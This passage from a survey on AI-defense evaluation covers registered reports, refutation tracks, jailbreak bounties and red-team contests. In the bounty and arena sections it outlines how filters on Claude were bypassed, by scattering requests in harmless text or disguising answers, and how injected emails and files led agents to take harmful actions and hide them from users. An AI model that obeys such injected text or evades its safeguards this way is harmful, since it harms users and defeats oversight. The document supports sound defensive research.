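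Researchers tuning a model's settings cannot know beforehand which values will work best, so Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, suggest registering the method of selection instead of the values. For an attack, authors can similarly register who attacks, what the attackers can see, how long they have and which metric decides the result, and leave the techniques open. The plan can also include conditional rules, such as doubling the number of queries for as long as each increase raises the attack success rate by more than five percentage points.

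Registering in two steps also helps. Hofman and colleagues propose that researchers who build predictive models register the problem before they train anything, and register the final model before they test it. They interviewed machine learning researchers who tried this in an exercise, and concluded that several might have overestimated their model's performance without it. Researchers developing a defense could register the claim and the threat model before they tune the defense, then register a fixed version just before the attack begins.

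Preregistration in psychology exists partly to stop researchers from trying many analyses and reporting only the one that worked. Selective reporting is much less of a problem for attacks. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) point out in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* that one good result can support a claim that a method helps in some setting, while a claim that it never helps has to cover every setting. A robustness claim also has to cover every case, so a single attack is enough to refute it. If an attacker tries a thousand ideas and reports only the one that worked, the break is still real, and anyone with access to the system can check it.

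An attack that was not in the registered plan should count against the defense if it succeeds within the threat model, but if it fails, it should not replace an attack the authors promised to run.

Fixing an attack budget in advance is risky because nobody knows yet how hard the defense will be to attack. With a smaller budget, Nasr and colleagues would have reported that DataSentinel withstood their attack. Testing the same attack on the undefended model might not reveal that the budget was too small, since the defended system may be much harder to attack. The authors could also test the attack on an older defense that has already been broken.

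Authors can also look at their results before registering a hypothesis. Søgaard and colleagues imagine Hippocrates examining all his patients and then registering only the hypothesis that already fits. Researchers could likewise test their defense privately and register an attack they know will fail. Naming outside attackers in the plan makes this much harder, and Stage 1 reviewers could also ask for a list of every attack the authors have already tried.

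Delay is a particular problem for language models. If Stage 1 review takes months, the model named in the plan may be out of date when the attack starts. Researchers could register a rule for choosing the model, such as using the newest version available on the day testing begins.

### Evidence from psychology

Psychologists have the most experience with registered reports. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared all 71 published registered reports they had found by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but in only 44% of the registered reports.

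Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that registered reports reduce publication bias, false positives or both. But papers weren't randomly assigned to the two formats, so some of the gap between the formats could arise because researchers choose registered reports for hypotheses they are less sure about.

*Preregistration in practice* summarizes two other comparisons, in which the researchers counted ordinary preregistered studies together with registered reports. One team found positive results in 64% of preregistered and 79% of other publications, and the other found 48% and 66%. These smaller gaps would make sense if accepting a paper before its results are known matters more than posting a plan. But the figures for papers without preregistration range from 66% to 96%, so differences in how the teams selected and counted papers may explain much of the difference in gaps.

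Parapsychology, the study of supposed abilities such as telepathy, is a useful test of registered reports because most scientists doubt that the effects exist. If the effects don't exist, nearly every significant result is a false positive. *Registered reports: an early example and analysis* compares papers from a journal in this field. In 25 registered reports, 8.4% of 131 tests were significant, compared with 28.4% of 232 tests in 35 other papers. Chance alone would produce about 5% at the usual threshold. The gap is hard to explain by registered reports testing riskier hypotheses, and it suggests that ordinary publication let through many false positives.

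Registration works less well when nobody has to publish the outcome. *Study preregistration*, a 2026 analysis of a registry in the same field, found significant results for 16% of preregistered hypotheses and 46.6% of those not preregistered. Only 38 of the 53 studies registered as tests of a hypothesis had posted results. Some of the other 15 may still have been running, but readers cannot tell. A venue that grants defense papers in-principle acceptance would need to list them publicly and record any that the authors withdraw.

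Registered reports don't seem to be duller than ordinary papers. According to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics, mostly in psychology and neuroscience. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigor and found no difference in novelty or creativity. Careful researchers may be more likely to choose the format, which could explain some of the difference in rigor, although half of the pairs of papers compared shared a lead author or a journal.

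None of these studies measures whether positive claims in registered reports are more likely to survive later tests, which is what matters most for defenses. O'Mahony's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, started from the observation that there was relatively little evidence that the format works as intended. In psychology, the format is associated with more published negative results. If the same happened with defenses, more failures would be published, which would be a clear gain, but the reliability of the remaining robustness claims would still depend on how good the registered attacks were.

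### Trials in machine learning and security

Machine learning researchers have tried the format on a small scale. After a first trial in computer vision in 2019, organizers ran a workshop at NeurIPS 2020, where authors submitted an experimental protocol without results and carried it out after acceptance. The proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contain 23 papers. The organizers called it a successful pilot and repeated it in 2021, but dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists only three papers under *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* and shows no later edition. The reason for the drop is unclear from these counts. Researchers may have lost interest, failed to finish their experiments or published elsewhere.

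One of the 2020 papers is close to a registered defense. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Simulated Cerebellum* (Yuezhang, Li and Chen, 2021) registered a plan to test whether three features of the cerebellum, including network width, would make a simulated network harder to fool. None of the three brought a significant improvement, and the workshop published the result anyway. Yuezhang and colleagues also concluded that the real cerebellum is probably vulnerable, which is a stronger claim than their simulation supports. Acceptance in principle doesn't prevent overstatement, so Stage 2 reviewers still have to compare the conclusions with the results.

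No language model defense appears to have been published as a registered report. The two workshop volumes contain none, and only one paper in them has language models in its title.

Computer security has a longer-running example in fuzzing, which finds bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *FUZZING2022 Proceedings Front Matter* (2022) describes the two-stage process introduced at the first International Fuzzing Workshop, held alongside the security conference NDSS in April 2022. Reviewers first judge the significance and novelty of the idea and the soundness of the method. According to the workshop, acceptance does not depend on the strength of any preliminary results. Authors present their drafts and get comments at the workshop, then run the full experiments and submit to the journal ACM TOSEM. Some of the same reviewers handle both stages, and the journal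 also evaluates the authors' software.

The workshop held its fifth edition in February 2026, and registered reports were still its main track, according to NDSS's *Call for Papers*. Security researchers in at least one specialty are evidently willing to work this way. There seem to be no public figures on how many accepted plans reached the journal, how many reported negative results or how well the findings held up.

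Some of the fuzzing reports examine tools and methods that researchers take for granted. Fioralldi, Mantovani and colleagues (2022) set out to test design choices in AFL, a fuzzer that many researchers build on but whose inner workings had largely gone unexamined. In *The Things That Count*, Holl, Weiß and Borgolte (2026) examined how a standard benchmark measures the amount of program code a fuzzer reaches, and found problems at every stage of the analysis. Similar work on the automated judges and attacks used in defense papers would suit this format, because researchers can specify the method fully in advance.

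Reviewers of defenses would have to examine the attack plan more closely than fuzzing reviewers examine an experiment plan. A defense looks good when attackers find nothing, so a poorly run attack makes it look better. A poorly run fuzzing experiment usually makes the fuzzer look worse, because a fuzzer has to find bugs to show that it works.

### The debate in natural language processing

Van Miltenburg and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no natural language processing journal that offered registered reports. They found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned preregistration. They expected the format to improve study designs, reduce publication bias and ease the rush to publish, because authors with an accepted plan can take their time without fear that a rival will publish first.

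Søgaard and colleagues set out the opposing case in a dialogue between two invented philosophers. Their main worry is that preregistration would push NLP toward testing safe, well-formed hypotheses. Much useful work starts with curiosity about how a model behaves, and researchers often cannot predict which of its properties will matter. Defense research also needs exploration, since somebody has to try odd ideas before there is anything to register. A venue could let authors publish such ideas under an exploratory label, as long as they don't claim robustness.

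They also suggest that registration could change how researchers compete. Others may avoid an idea that a team has registered, even if that team then does the work badly or not at all. People who have publicly committed to a hypothesis may also defend it harder. Having outside attackers test a defense reduces the second risk because the verdict doesn't depend on the authors' enthusiasm. The first risk is less worrying than it sounds, since the field already has many similar defenses and too few people testing them.

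Reviewers' time is a more practical obstacle. Every registered report needs two rounds of review, in a field that has trouble finding qualified reviewers for one. Using the same reviewers for both stages would save some time, and a good Stage 1 review may prevent a paper that isn't worth writing, but the total workload would probably still rise.

Søgaard and colleagues favor requiring registration only for work that tests a hypothesis in an area where a false positive could do serious harm, such as legal or medical decision support. They argue that most of NLP can tolerate errors because the field is open and other researchers quickly correct mistakes.

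Errors in robustness claims arguably cause serious harm. For example, a company may give an assistant access to private email because it believes a false claim. The argument that errors are corrected quickly is also weak here, because correction depends on someone attacking the defense again, and few researchers do. A rule limited to papers that claim robustness against an adaptive attacker would not affect the rest of the field, and authors could avoid it by claiming less.

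### The proposal for a refutation track

Registered reports apply before a defense is published. For defenses already in print, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues proposed a different remedy in a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. They want NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three main machine learning conferences, to create a track for papers that challenge earlier research, starting with a pilot. Authors could also submit critiques of their own work.

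Schaeffer and colleagues argue that conferences have no good way to correct their mistakes. Journals can attach corrections to a paper or force its retraction, but conferences leave this to the paper's authors. Reviewers have only a few weeks to examine a submission, and finding a deep flaw usually takes longer. Critics often turn to blogs and social media, where no independent reviewer checks their arguments. Peer-reviewed critiques in less prominent outlets get little attention. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples that received 2% as many citations as the paper it criticized.

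Main conference tracks accept some refutations, including the 2018 study in which Athalye and colleagues broke seven defenses. But Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such papers have a harder time in review, because reviewers may not care about the work being refuted or may have ties to its authors. They compare their proposed refutation track to the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track, which the conference created because authors had too little incentive to do that work and the usual review criteria did not fit it.

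They chose the word "refutations" because a study can be reproducible and still mislead. This is often true of broken defenses. Rerunning the original, weak attack will probably give the same low attack success rate, and the flaw appears only with a better attack.

A registered plan would also make a defense easier to refute by giving critics a precise claim to test. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Carlini's complaint that InstaHide's designers called their method private without defining the term, so nobody could ever claim to have broken it. A defense paper with no threat model can't be refuted for the same reason.

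Reviewers in the new track would apply four principles:

- **Rigor.** Critics must supply evidence that reviewers can check for themselves, such as experiments, proofs or a new analysis of the data.
- **Substance.** The critique must concern a central claim, method or assumption. Reviewers should reject complaints about minor details or missing credit.
- **Constructiveness.** Critics should correct the record and help future research, keep a professional tone and write about the work, not the people who did it.
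- **Significance.** Reviewers should consider how influential the original work is and how much the critique changes the field's understanding.

Reviewers for the refutation track could check that the original authors have had a chance to respond to the objections. Anonymous review might not be possible, since the evidence may include public exchanges between the two sides. The conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it concerns, much as journals link corrections.

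The significance test makes sense if reviewers are scarce, but it favors critiques of famous papers. Attackers already prefer prominent targets, so the many little-known defenses would remain mostly untested. A venue could make an exception for papers that test a group of little-known defenses at once. Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen image defenses in a single paper in 2020.

### Risks and adoption

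Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the track could attract petty or hostile submissions, or campaigns against researchers whose papers are highly cited. They rely on the four principles and a right of reply to limit this. A claim to have broken a defense is easier to handle than most critiques, because the two sides can run the attack and see whether it works. They may still disagree about whether it stayed within the threat model.

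Refutations can also be wrong. One example in the proposal concerns Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a robustness defense for image classifiers. Critics first claimed that it was not robust, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend strict review, possibly several rounds of exchange, and a special role for the original authors. For defenses, the simplest safeguard is to run the critics' attack inputs on the original authors' system, as the teams did in the honeypot case.

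No major machine learning conference appears to have adopted a refutations and critiques track by October 2026. A panel at NeurIPS 2025, *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem*, discussed the proposal. The closest development is a reproducibility track, which NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) announced as the first official venue for reproducibility work within a major machine learning conference. The track grew out of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Joelle Pineau started in 2018.

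Under NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, authors must first get their paper accepted by the journal TMLR, and a committee then checks that it suits the track. The papers will appear in TMLR's proceedings, not NeurIPS's, but authors will present them at the conference in Sydney in December. The track covers claims published since 2025 in top machine learning conferences and journals. Read literally, that excludes JBShield, which appeared at a security conference, and all defenses that exist only as preprints.

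The track invites papers that test specific claims, so a new attack on a published defense could qualify if its authors present it as a test of the robustness claim. But reproducibility has to be the central focus, so a paper whose main contribution is a new attack might not fit. The organizers value a careful failure to reproduce a result as much as a confirmation.

### Effect on published claims

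Schaeffer and colleagues expect a refutation track to encourage more careful work, because authors would know that others might check it. This is plausible, but the effect depends on how likely a check is and how much a refutation harms the authors. A team whose defense is broken a year after publication has already benefited from the paper. Nobody seems to have measured whether the prospect of refutation changes how authors evaluate their defenses.

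Without such a deterrent, the track would only correct claims after publication. Suppose a conference publishes 100 defenses, 80 of them breakable. Attackers test 50 at random, 40 of them breakable, and break 70% of those 40, producing 28 refutations. Of the 72 defenses with no refutation, 52 (72%) are still breakable, compared with 80% before testing, so readers have learned little about them. The measured survival rate would also fall from 100% to 72%, even though the defenses have not changed.

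Readers would learn more if attackers also published their failures. Of the 50 defenses that the attackers tested, 22 held, and 12 of those 22 (55%) are breakable. Readers can use the 55% figure only if they know which defenses the attackers tested. A refutation track would not accept a report from an attacker who spends a month on a defense and fails to break it. The reproducibility track accepts confirmations, and with a registered report the venue would agree, before the attacker started, to publish the result.

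## Bounties for breaking a defense

The owner of a defense can offer a cash bounty to people who break it, whereas a refutation track rewards them with a publication. AI companies have run several bounties on the safeguards meant to stop their models from helping people make weapons, but academic defenses rarely have one.

### The parts of a bounty

A bounty's organizer has to choose the target, what counts as success, who may enter, the reward, who judges and what anyone may publish. These choices vary widely across three programs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first bounty on filters that guard its Claude models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covers questions about biological weapons. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest for image classifiers.

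| | Anthropic's first bounty | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty | The 2018 contest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind prototype filters | GPT-5.5 | Any classifier with public code and weights |
| Success | One method that gets detailed answers to ten forbidden questions | One prompt that gets answers to five questions without triggering moderation | One clear photo of a bird that the classifier confidently calls a bicycle, or the reverse |
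| Entrants | 405 invited people | People OpenAI invites or accepts | Anyone, though teams without a published paper had to ask |
| Price | Up to $15,000 | $25,000 to the first winner | A small prize per break, and half the pool for a defense that lasts 90 days |
| Judge | A language model with a scoring guide | OpenAI | At least three people, who must agree |
| Publication | Anthropic published totals | A nondisclosure agreement covers everything | Organizers publish all attacks weekly |

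Both companies pay the full bounty only for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on all or nearly all the questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues argue that someone without training would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon, and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one.

### When skilled attackers stay away

An attacker deciding whether to enter can compare the likely reward with the cost of trying:

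expected payoff = q × R − c

Here q is the attacker's chance of winning, R is the reward, and c is the value of the time the attempt takes. If a skilled attacker's time is worth $150 an hour and a serious attempt takes 30 hours, c is $4,500. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants took 33 hours on average to seriously break one of Anthropic's later systems.

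| Chance of winning | Reward | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $15,000 | +$3,000 |
| 10% | $15,000 | −$3,000 |
| 10% | $50,000 | +$500 |
| 2% | $50,000 | −$3,500 |

If an attempt to break a defense costs c and succeeds with probability q, the attacker breaks even on average when the reward is c/q. For an attempt that costs $4,500, that is $45,000 at a 10% chance of success and $225,000 at 2%. A fixed reward therefore attracts fewer skilled people as the defense gets harder to break, and the owner may mistake their absence for robustness.

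Competition also discourages attackers when only the first to succeed gets paid. Suppose three equally skilled attackers each spend $4,500 trying to break a defense with a $15,000 bounty, and each has a 50% chance of succeeding. At least one succeeds 87.5% of the time, so each has about a 29% chance of being first. Each attacker's expected payoff is a loss of about $125, compared with a gain of $3,000 for a lone attacker, even though the defense is easy to break.

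Breaking a defense can also earn the attacker a publication. If an attacker has a 10% chance of winning $15,000 and values the resulting paper at $30,000, an attempt that costs $4,500 breaks even on average. If a nondisclosure agreement prevents publication, the same attempt has an expected loss of $3,000.

### What an unclaimed bounty shows

Suppose each of n attempts succeeds independently with probability p. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that the failures leave plausible, the 95% upper bound:

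p ≈ 3/n

If n independent attempts to break a defense all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt is about 3/n, where 3 approximates −ln 0.05. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, 183 people actively took part in the first bounty and none found a universal jailbreak. The bound is therefore 3/183, or about 1.6% per participant. At that rate, a second group of 183 people would have a 95% chance of including someone who finds one. The same holds for any n, so the bound never rules out success in a second round of the same size.

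Real attempts to break a defense aren't independent, since one person's thousand queries may all be variations on a single idea. Anthropic's most recent system in the 2026 paper received about 198,000 queries, and none led to a universal jailbreak. Treating the queries as independent gives an upper bound on the success rate of 1.5 in 100,000 per query, but if they contained only 50 different ideas, the bound would be 6% per idea.

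The average attacker also matters less than the best one. Suppose 180 of the 183 participants had no chance of breaking the defense and the other three each had a 30% chance. The bounty would go unclaimed 34% of the time, yet one more attacker as good as those three would still have a 30% chance. Cunningham and colleagues report a similar case, in which bounty participants made 569,000 queries to a two-stage system without finding a single jailbreak that got it to answer all the target questions. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

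### Anthropic's bounties and public demo

Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that check the main model's inputs and outputs and block content in forbidden categories. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model generates from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants in the first bounty spent 4,720 hours on the prototype, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. No participant got answers to all ten questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

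From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let the public try to break an improved version of the defense by getting the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, because the second required feeding the model parts of an answer.

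One universal jailbreak among 339 participants is a rate of 0.3%, well below the 1.6% bound from the first bounty, so the two results are compatible with both systems being equally strong. The demo was also easier to break in some respects, because participants got instant feedback from an automated grader and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week. In normal use, Anthropic could investigate people who repeatedly trigger the filters.

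Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day and eventually paid $55,000 to the four who passed. That is about $15 per hour of all participants' combined time. The winners earned much more per hour, so the prize suited people who were confident of winning.

Cunningham and colleagues then compared four systems in bounties with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted a break as high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

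| System | Queries | High-risk breaks | Breaks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for input and output, as in 2025 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads output together with input | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap filter, with a stronger one for suspicious exchanges | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| A two-stage design whose first stage reads the model's internal activations | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

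High-risk breaks per thousand queries fell from 0.019 for the first system to 0.005 for the last, but the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk breaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. They would produce no break that worked on all eight questions about 32% of the time. The drop is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the last system is harder to break.

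Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems. It raised the top reward, gave participants sample questions with scoring guides, and replaced four of the eight questions. These changes probably helped attackers. But Anthropic cut rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged some partial breaks.

Anthropic benefited from the bounty whether or not anyone won. In further testing of the 2025 design, it found that attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that a filter reading only the output missed it. The company responded with a filter that reads both sides of the exchange. It also runs a standing bounty, which its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes as open to accepted applicants at any time, with free access to a test model.

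### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer ten biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts. The GPT-5.5 program, which opened in April 2026, cut the number of questions to five. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned it into a continuing private program and raised the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

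Under the payoff model, doubling the reward makes a $4,500 attempt worthwhile at a 9% chance of success instead of 18%, so the increase may attract people who had stayed away. It is unclear from the increase whether anyone had claimed the earlier reward, and OpenAI does not appear to have published the number of participants, their hours or the results. Without these, outsiders cannot calculate even the 3/n bound. OpenAI runs a separate Safety Bug Bounty, which also seems to have no published results on how well model safeguards hold up.

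### Disputes over what counts as a break

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) criticized Anthropic's first bounty for not counting partial jailbreaks, arguing that a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. He is right if one answer can do serious harm by itself. Anthropic's rule makes more sense if the harm requires help with every step. The same data can support both views. The two-stage system, for example, had five high-risk breaks, but none covered all eight questions. Owners can avoid much of this dispute by publishing how many attackers reached each level, as Anthropic did for the demo.

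An apparent break can also come from a flaw outside the defense. One participant in the first bounty seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error that let users receive up to 128 tokens of text after the filter had flagged it. They did not count it against the filter, which is fair if the claim concerns only the filter. A claim that the deployed system was robust would have been false, because a person misusing it would still have received the text.

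Automated judges also make errors. In the demo, the grader refused to score about 1% of submissions overall and 10% for one question. Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a corrected rerun. The owner also has a stake in the result, even when it judges honestly. The 2018 contest planned for this by letting either side appeal to a review board. Board members could not win prizes and would step aside in cases involving their co-authors or institutions.

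### Secrecy terms

OpenAI's confidentiality agreement for bounty participants covers every prompt, answer, finding and communication. Keeping the prompts secret limits misuse, but participants also can't warn people who rely on similar defenses, and readers can't check the company's account.

Much of the information from a bounty is harmless without the attack prompts. Anthropic published the number of participants, their estimated hours, the payouts and the general kinds of attack that worked, and named the winners. Companies could publish the same details after a fixed delay, including when nobody wins. Academic bounties would need even less secrecy, because researchers can test most defenses on harmless tasks. For example, an attacker can show that a prompt-injection defense fails by making an assistant print a fixed word or call an unrelated tool, without producing anything dangerous.

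### The 2018 contest

Brown and colleagues, most of them at Google, planned to reward people who built defenses as well as those who broke them. Defenders would submit a classifier that labeled each image as a bird or a bicycle or declined to answer. It would have to be right on at least 80% of a set of ordinary images, so it couldn't decline everything. Attackers would have the full code and weights and could submit any image. One confident mistake on a clear image would break the defense. The first defense to last 90 days would win half the prize pool.

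Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, promised to open the prize phase once the community had defended against three fixed attacks in a warm-up. The organizers knew that passing the warm-up would prove little, because they had built a trivial defense that stopped two of the attacks by adding random noise to the image and rounding the classifier's output.

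A classifier submitted in December 2019 scored 100% against all three attacks. In April 2020, the organizers wrote on the project's page (reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*) that they were checking the entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The project's code last changed in September 2020, and Good First Issue's index entry *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, updated in December 2025, shows nothing later. The prize phase seems never to have opened, and no explanation is easy to find.

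The plan might also have rewarded defenses for being ignored. If a break earned $1,000 and took a skilled attacker 30 hours, few would try, and a weak defense could last 90 days and win the large prize. Rival defenders would have had some reason to attack it, since breaking it would preserve their own chance at the prize. Paying attackers in proportion to the defender's prize would be a more reliable remedy.

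### Evidence from software and psychology

Software companies have paid for reports of security flaws for much longer. GitHub's *Two years of bounties* reports that the company's program received 7,050 submissions, of which 1,772 deserved a closer look and 102 described medium- or high-risk flaws. GitHub paid $95,300 to 58 people, or about $930 per serious flaw. That figure doesn't include the work of sorting through about 69 submissions for each one.

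These numbers show that a company can find many real problems in a product on a modest budget, but they are one company's own, and without a comparison we can't tell how many of the flaws its staff would have found anyway. Software flaws are also easier to repair than weaknesses in a model, because programmers can usually remove a specific error, while a change that blocks one jailbreak may leave similar ones working.

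ERROR, a project that Malte Elson of the University of Bern helped found, applies the idea to influential published papers, mainly in psychology. Slashdot's *Pay Researchers to Spot Errors in Published Papers* quotes Elson as saying that reviewers receive up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper, whatever they find, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs depending on how serious the errors are. Authors receive 250 francs for cooperating, and another 250 if reviewers find no errors or only minor ones.

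The base fee solves the payoff problem because even a reviewer who expects to find nothing gets paid. But recruitment has been difficult. Authors must agree to take part, and early on they had accepted only 13 of almost 60 invitations. Many reviewers also declined or stopped replying. ERROR planned 100 reviews in four years but had finished only nine at a later count, with eight more under way. Money was also tight. Science Surf's *A bug bounty program in science* puts the budget at 250,000 francs, or 2,500 per planned review.

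The first review found only minor errors in a paper by Jan Wessel, who then ran a simulation and estimated a 96% chance that at least one error remained, according to Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors*. A defense that survives a bounty may likewise still have undiscovered flaws.

### A fund for academic defenses

Companies pay for bounties because they can repair the product, watch for suspicious users and avoid a costly incident. An academic team usually has no product to protect, but a few researchers have invited scrutiny anyway. One team, which had written a well-known paper on adversarial training, invited attacks on its own image classifier in a challenge listed by Ecosyste.ms and ranked the best ones on a leaderboard. The psychologist Ruben Arslan spent half of a small fellowship on rewards for finding errors in his own papers. He recounts in *Bug Bounty Program*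 that an anonymous form without payment had brought in only one submission.

Most authors won't volunteer, so a conference or journal could run a fund that covers every defense it accepts. It could offer a plain bounty or copy ERROR's mix of a fee and a bonus. For an attacker with a 10% chance of success, a $50,000 bounty and a $4,000 fee plus a $10,000 bonus are both worth $5,000 on average. But if the defense is weaker and the chance is really 50%, the bounty costs the fund $25,000 on average and the mix costs $9,000.

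A fee also goes to people who barely try, so the fund would have to vet the attackers and check their work, much as it would when hiring a held-out team. An open bounty needs less vetting and can attract someone with an unusual idea whom the organizers would never have thought to hire. A fund could split its money between fees and open bounties.

The 2018 plan also let authors put up the prize for breaking their own defense and get the money back if nobody succeeded. Under that rule, authors who expect a 90% chance of a break would expect to lose $4,500 of a $5,000 stake on average, while those who expect a 10% chance would expect to lose $500. Their willingness to stake money would therefore show something about how confident they are, though rich laboratories could easily afford to stake money on weak defenses. A stake also discourages cheating. If the venue supplied the whole reward, authors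 could plant a weakness and share the money with a friend who found it.

A fund that can't afford to test every defense should choose by lottery, so that little-known ones are tested too. Suppose a venue draws 30 of its 100 accepted defenses at random and pays one attacker to test each, and 15 of them break. About half of all 100 would probably break under the same effort, give or take 15 percentage points. If each attacker gets $4,000 plus a $10,000 bonus for a break, the total is $270,000, or $2,700 per accepted defense. Few academic authors could pay that, so the venue would need a sponsor with no say in which defenses are drawn or whether they count as broken.

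## Standing red-team arenas and competitions

A red-team arena puts many models or defenses on a shared platform, where the same people attack all of them for points and prizes. If the platform keeps running, each new model faces people who have practiced on older ones. A bounty covers only one owner's defense, and its organizer has to attract attackers from scratch.

### How an arena works

Gray Swan, a security company that computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University founded, runs what it calls the world's largest red-teaming network. One of its contests asked participants to attack 13 models from nine developers with prompt injections. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe how it worked:

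1. The organizers wrote 41 scenarios for AI agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer. Each scenario had a user's harmless request, a place in an email, file or web page for the attacker's text, and a harmful action to trigger.
2. The platform gave every model a random name, which differed from one participant to the next.
3. Participants chose a scenario and a model, wrote an attack, saw the response, and tried again as often as they liked.
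4. When an attack seemed to work, the participant submitted it. In most scenarios a program checked whether the model had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final answer hid this from the user.
5. The organizers paid prizes from a $40,000 pool and published each model's attack success rate (ASR), here the share of all attempts that worked.
6. They then reran a sample of 2,679 successful attacks on every model, and passed attack data to developers and government institutes.

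The contest ran in three waves over three weeks. 464 people made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The main results exclude the four scenarios from the first wave. The models appeared under random names, which kept participants from avoiding those with a reputation for being hard to break, and most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers.

Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know less. Like any measured attack success rate, though, these are only a lower bound on what better attackers with the same information could achieve.

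### One-off contests

Google Brain organized an early contest of this kind for image classifiers at the 2017 NIPS conference, now NeurIPS. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) argued that a competition provides weaker evidence of robustness than a proof, but is much closer to a real attack than a test by the defense's own designers.

Participants submitted programs that alter images to fool classifiers, classifiers that resist such attacks, or both. The organizers ran every attack on a set of images and then ran every defense on all the altered images. They ranked attacks by how often they fooled the defenses, and defenses by how many images they classified correctly. Participants could practice on 1,000 images, but the final ranking used 5,000 others that the organizers kept secret.

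The winning defense cleaned noise out of an image before classifying it. Attackers had written their programs without knowing which defenses they would face, and Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues noted that defenses of this type fail against attackers who know about them. In 2018 Anish Athalye and Nicholas Carlini, with full access to the published version of the winning team's method, cut its accuracy to zero. The contest correctly identified the best defense under its own threat model, but the ranking did not hold under a stronger one.

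In the 2024 capture-the-flag contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, each defending team protected a secret string in a language model's instructions. Teams could add more instructions, a filter written in code and a filter that used a second model. Other teams then chatted with the defended models and tried to extract the secrets. The organizers reported that attackers got past every defense at least once, and they published more than 137,000 of the chats. The models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, date from 2023 or earlier, so the result doesn't show how current models would perform. The format is still the closest to what defense research needs, because teams entered defenses they had designed themselves and outsiders attacked them.

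Participants in HackAPrompt, a public contest in 2023, wrote over 600,000 prompts against three models. They attacked prompt templates that the organizers had written, so the contest did not test any published defense.

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject tested published defenses. Participants wrote emails to make an email assistant take actions its user had not asked for. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025), the defenses were a text classifier, a classifier that reads the model's hidden states, a language model acting as judge, Spotlighting, and all of them combined. The organizers paired each defense with two models from 2024, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, so each scenario had ten levels, one for each pairing. The contest drew 621 registrations and had a $10,000 prize pool.

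Microsoft's scoring rules address a problem with fixed bounties, which attract fewer skilled people as a defense gets harder to break. Teams earned extra points for solving levels that few others had solved, so the hardest levels were worth the most. Teams also earned a bonus for being among the first to solve a level, which may discourage latecomers. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) released the participants' attacks as a public dataset.

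When a one-off contest ends, attackers stop submitting new attacks, and the data becomes a fixed set. Testing a new defense on the LLMail-Inject emails is therefore a static evaluation, even though the emails were originally adaptive attacks on other defenses.

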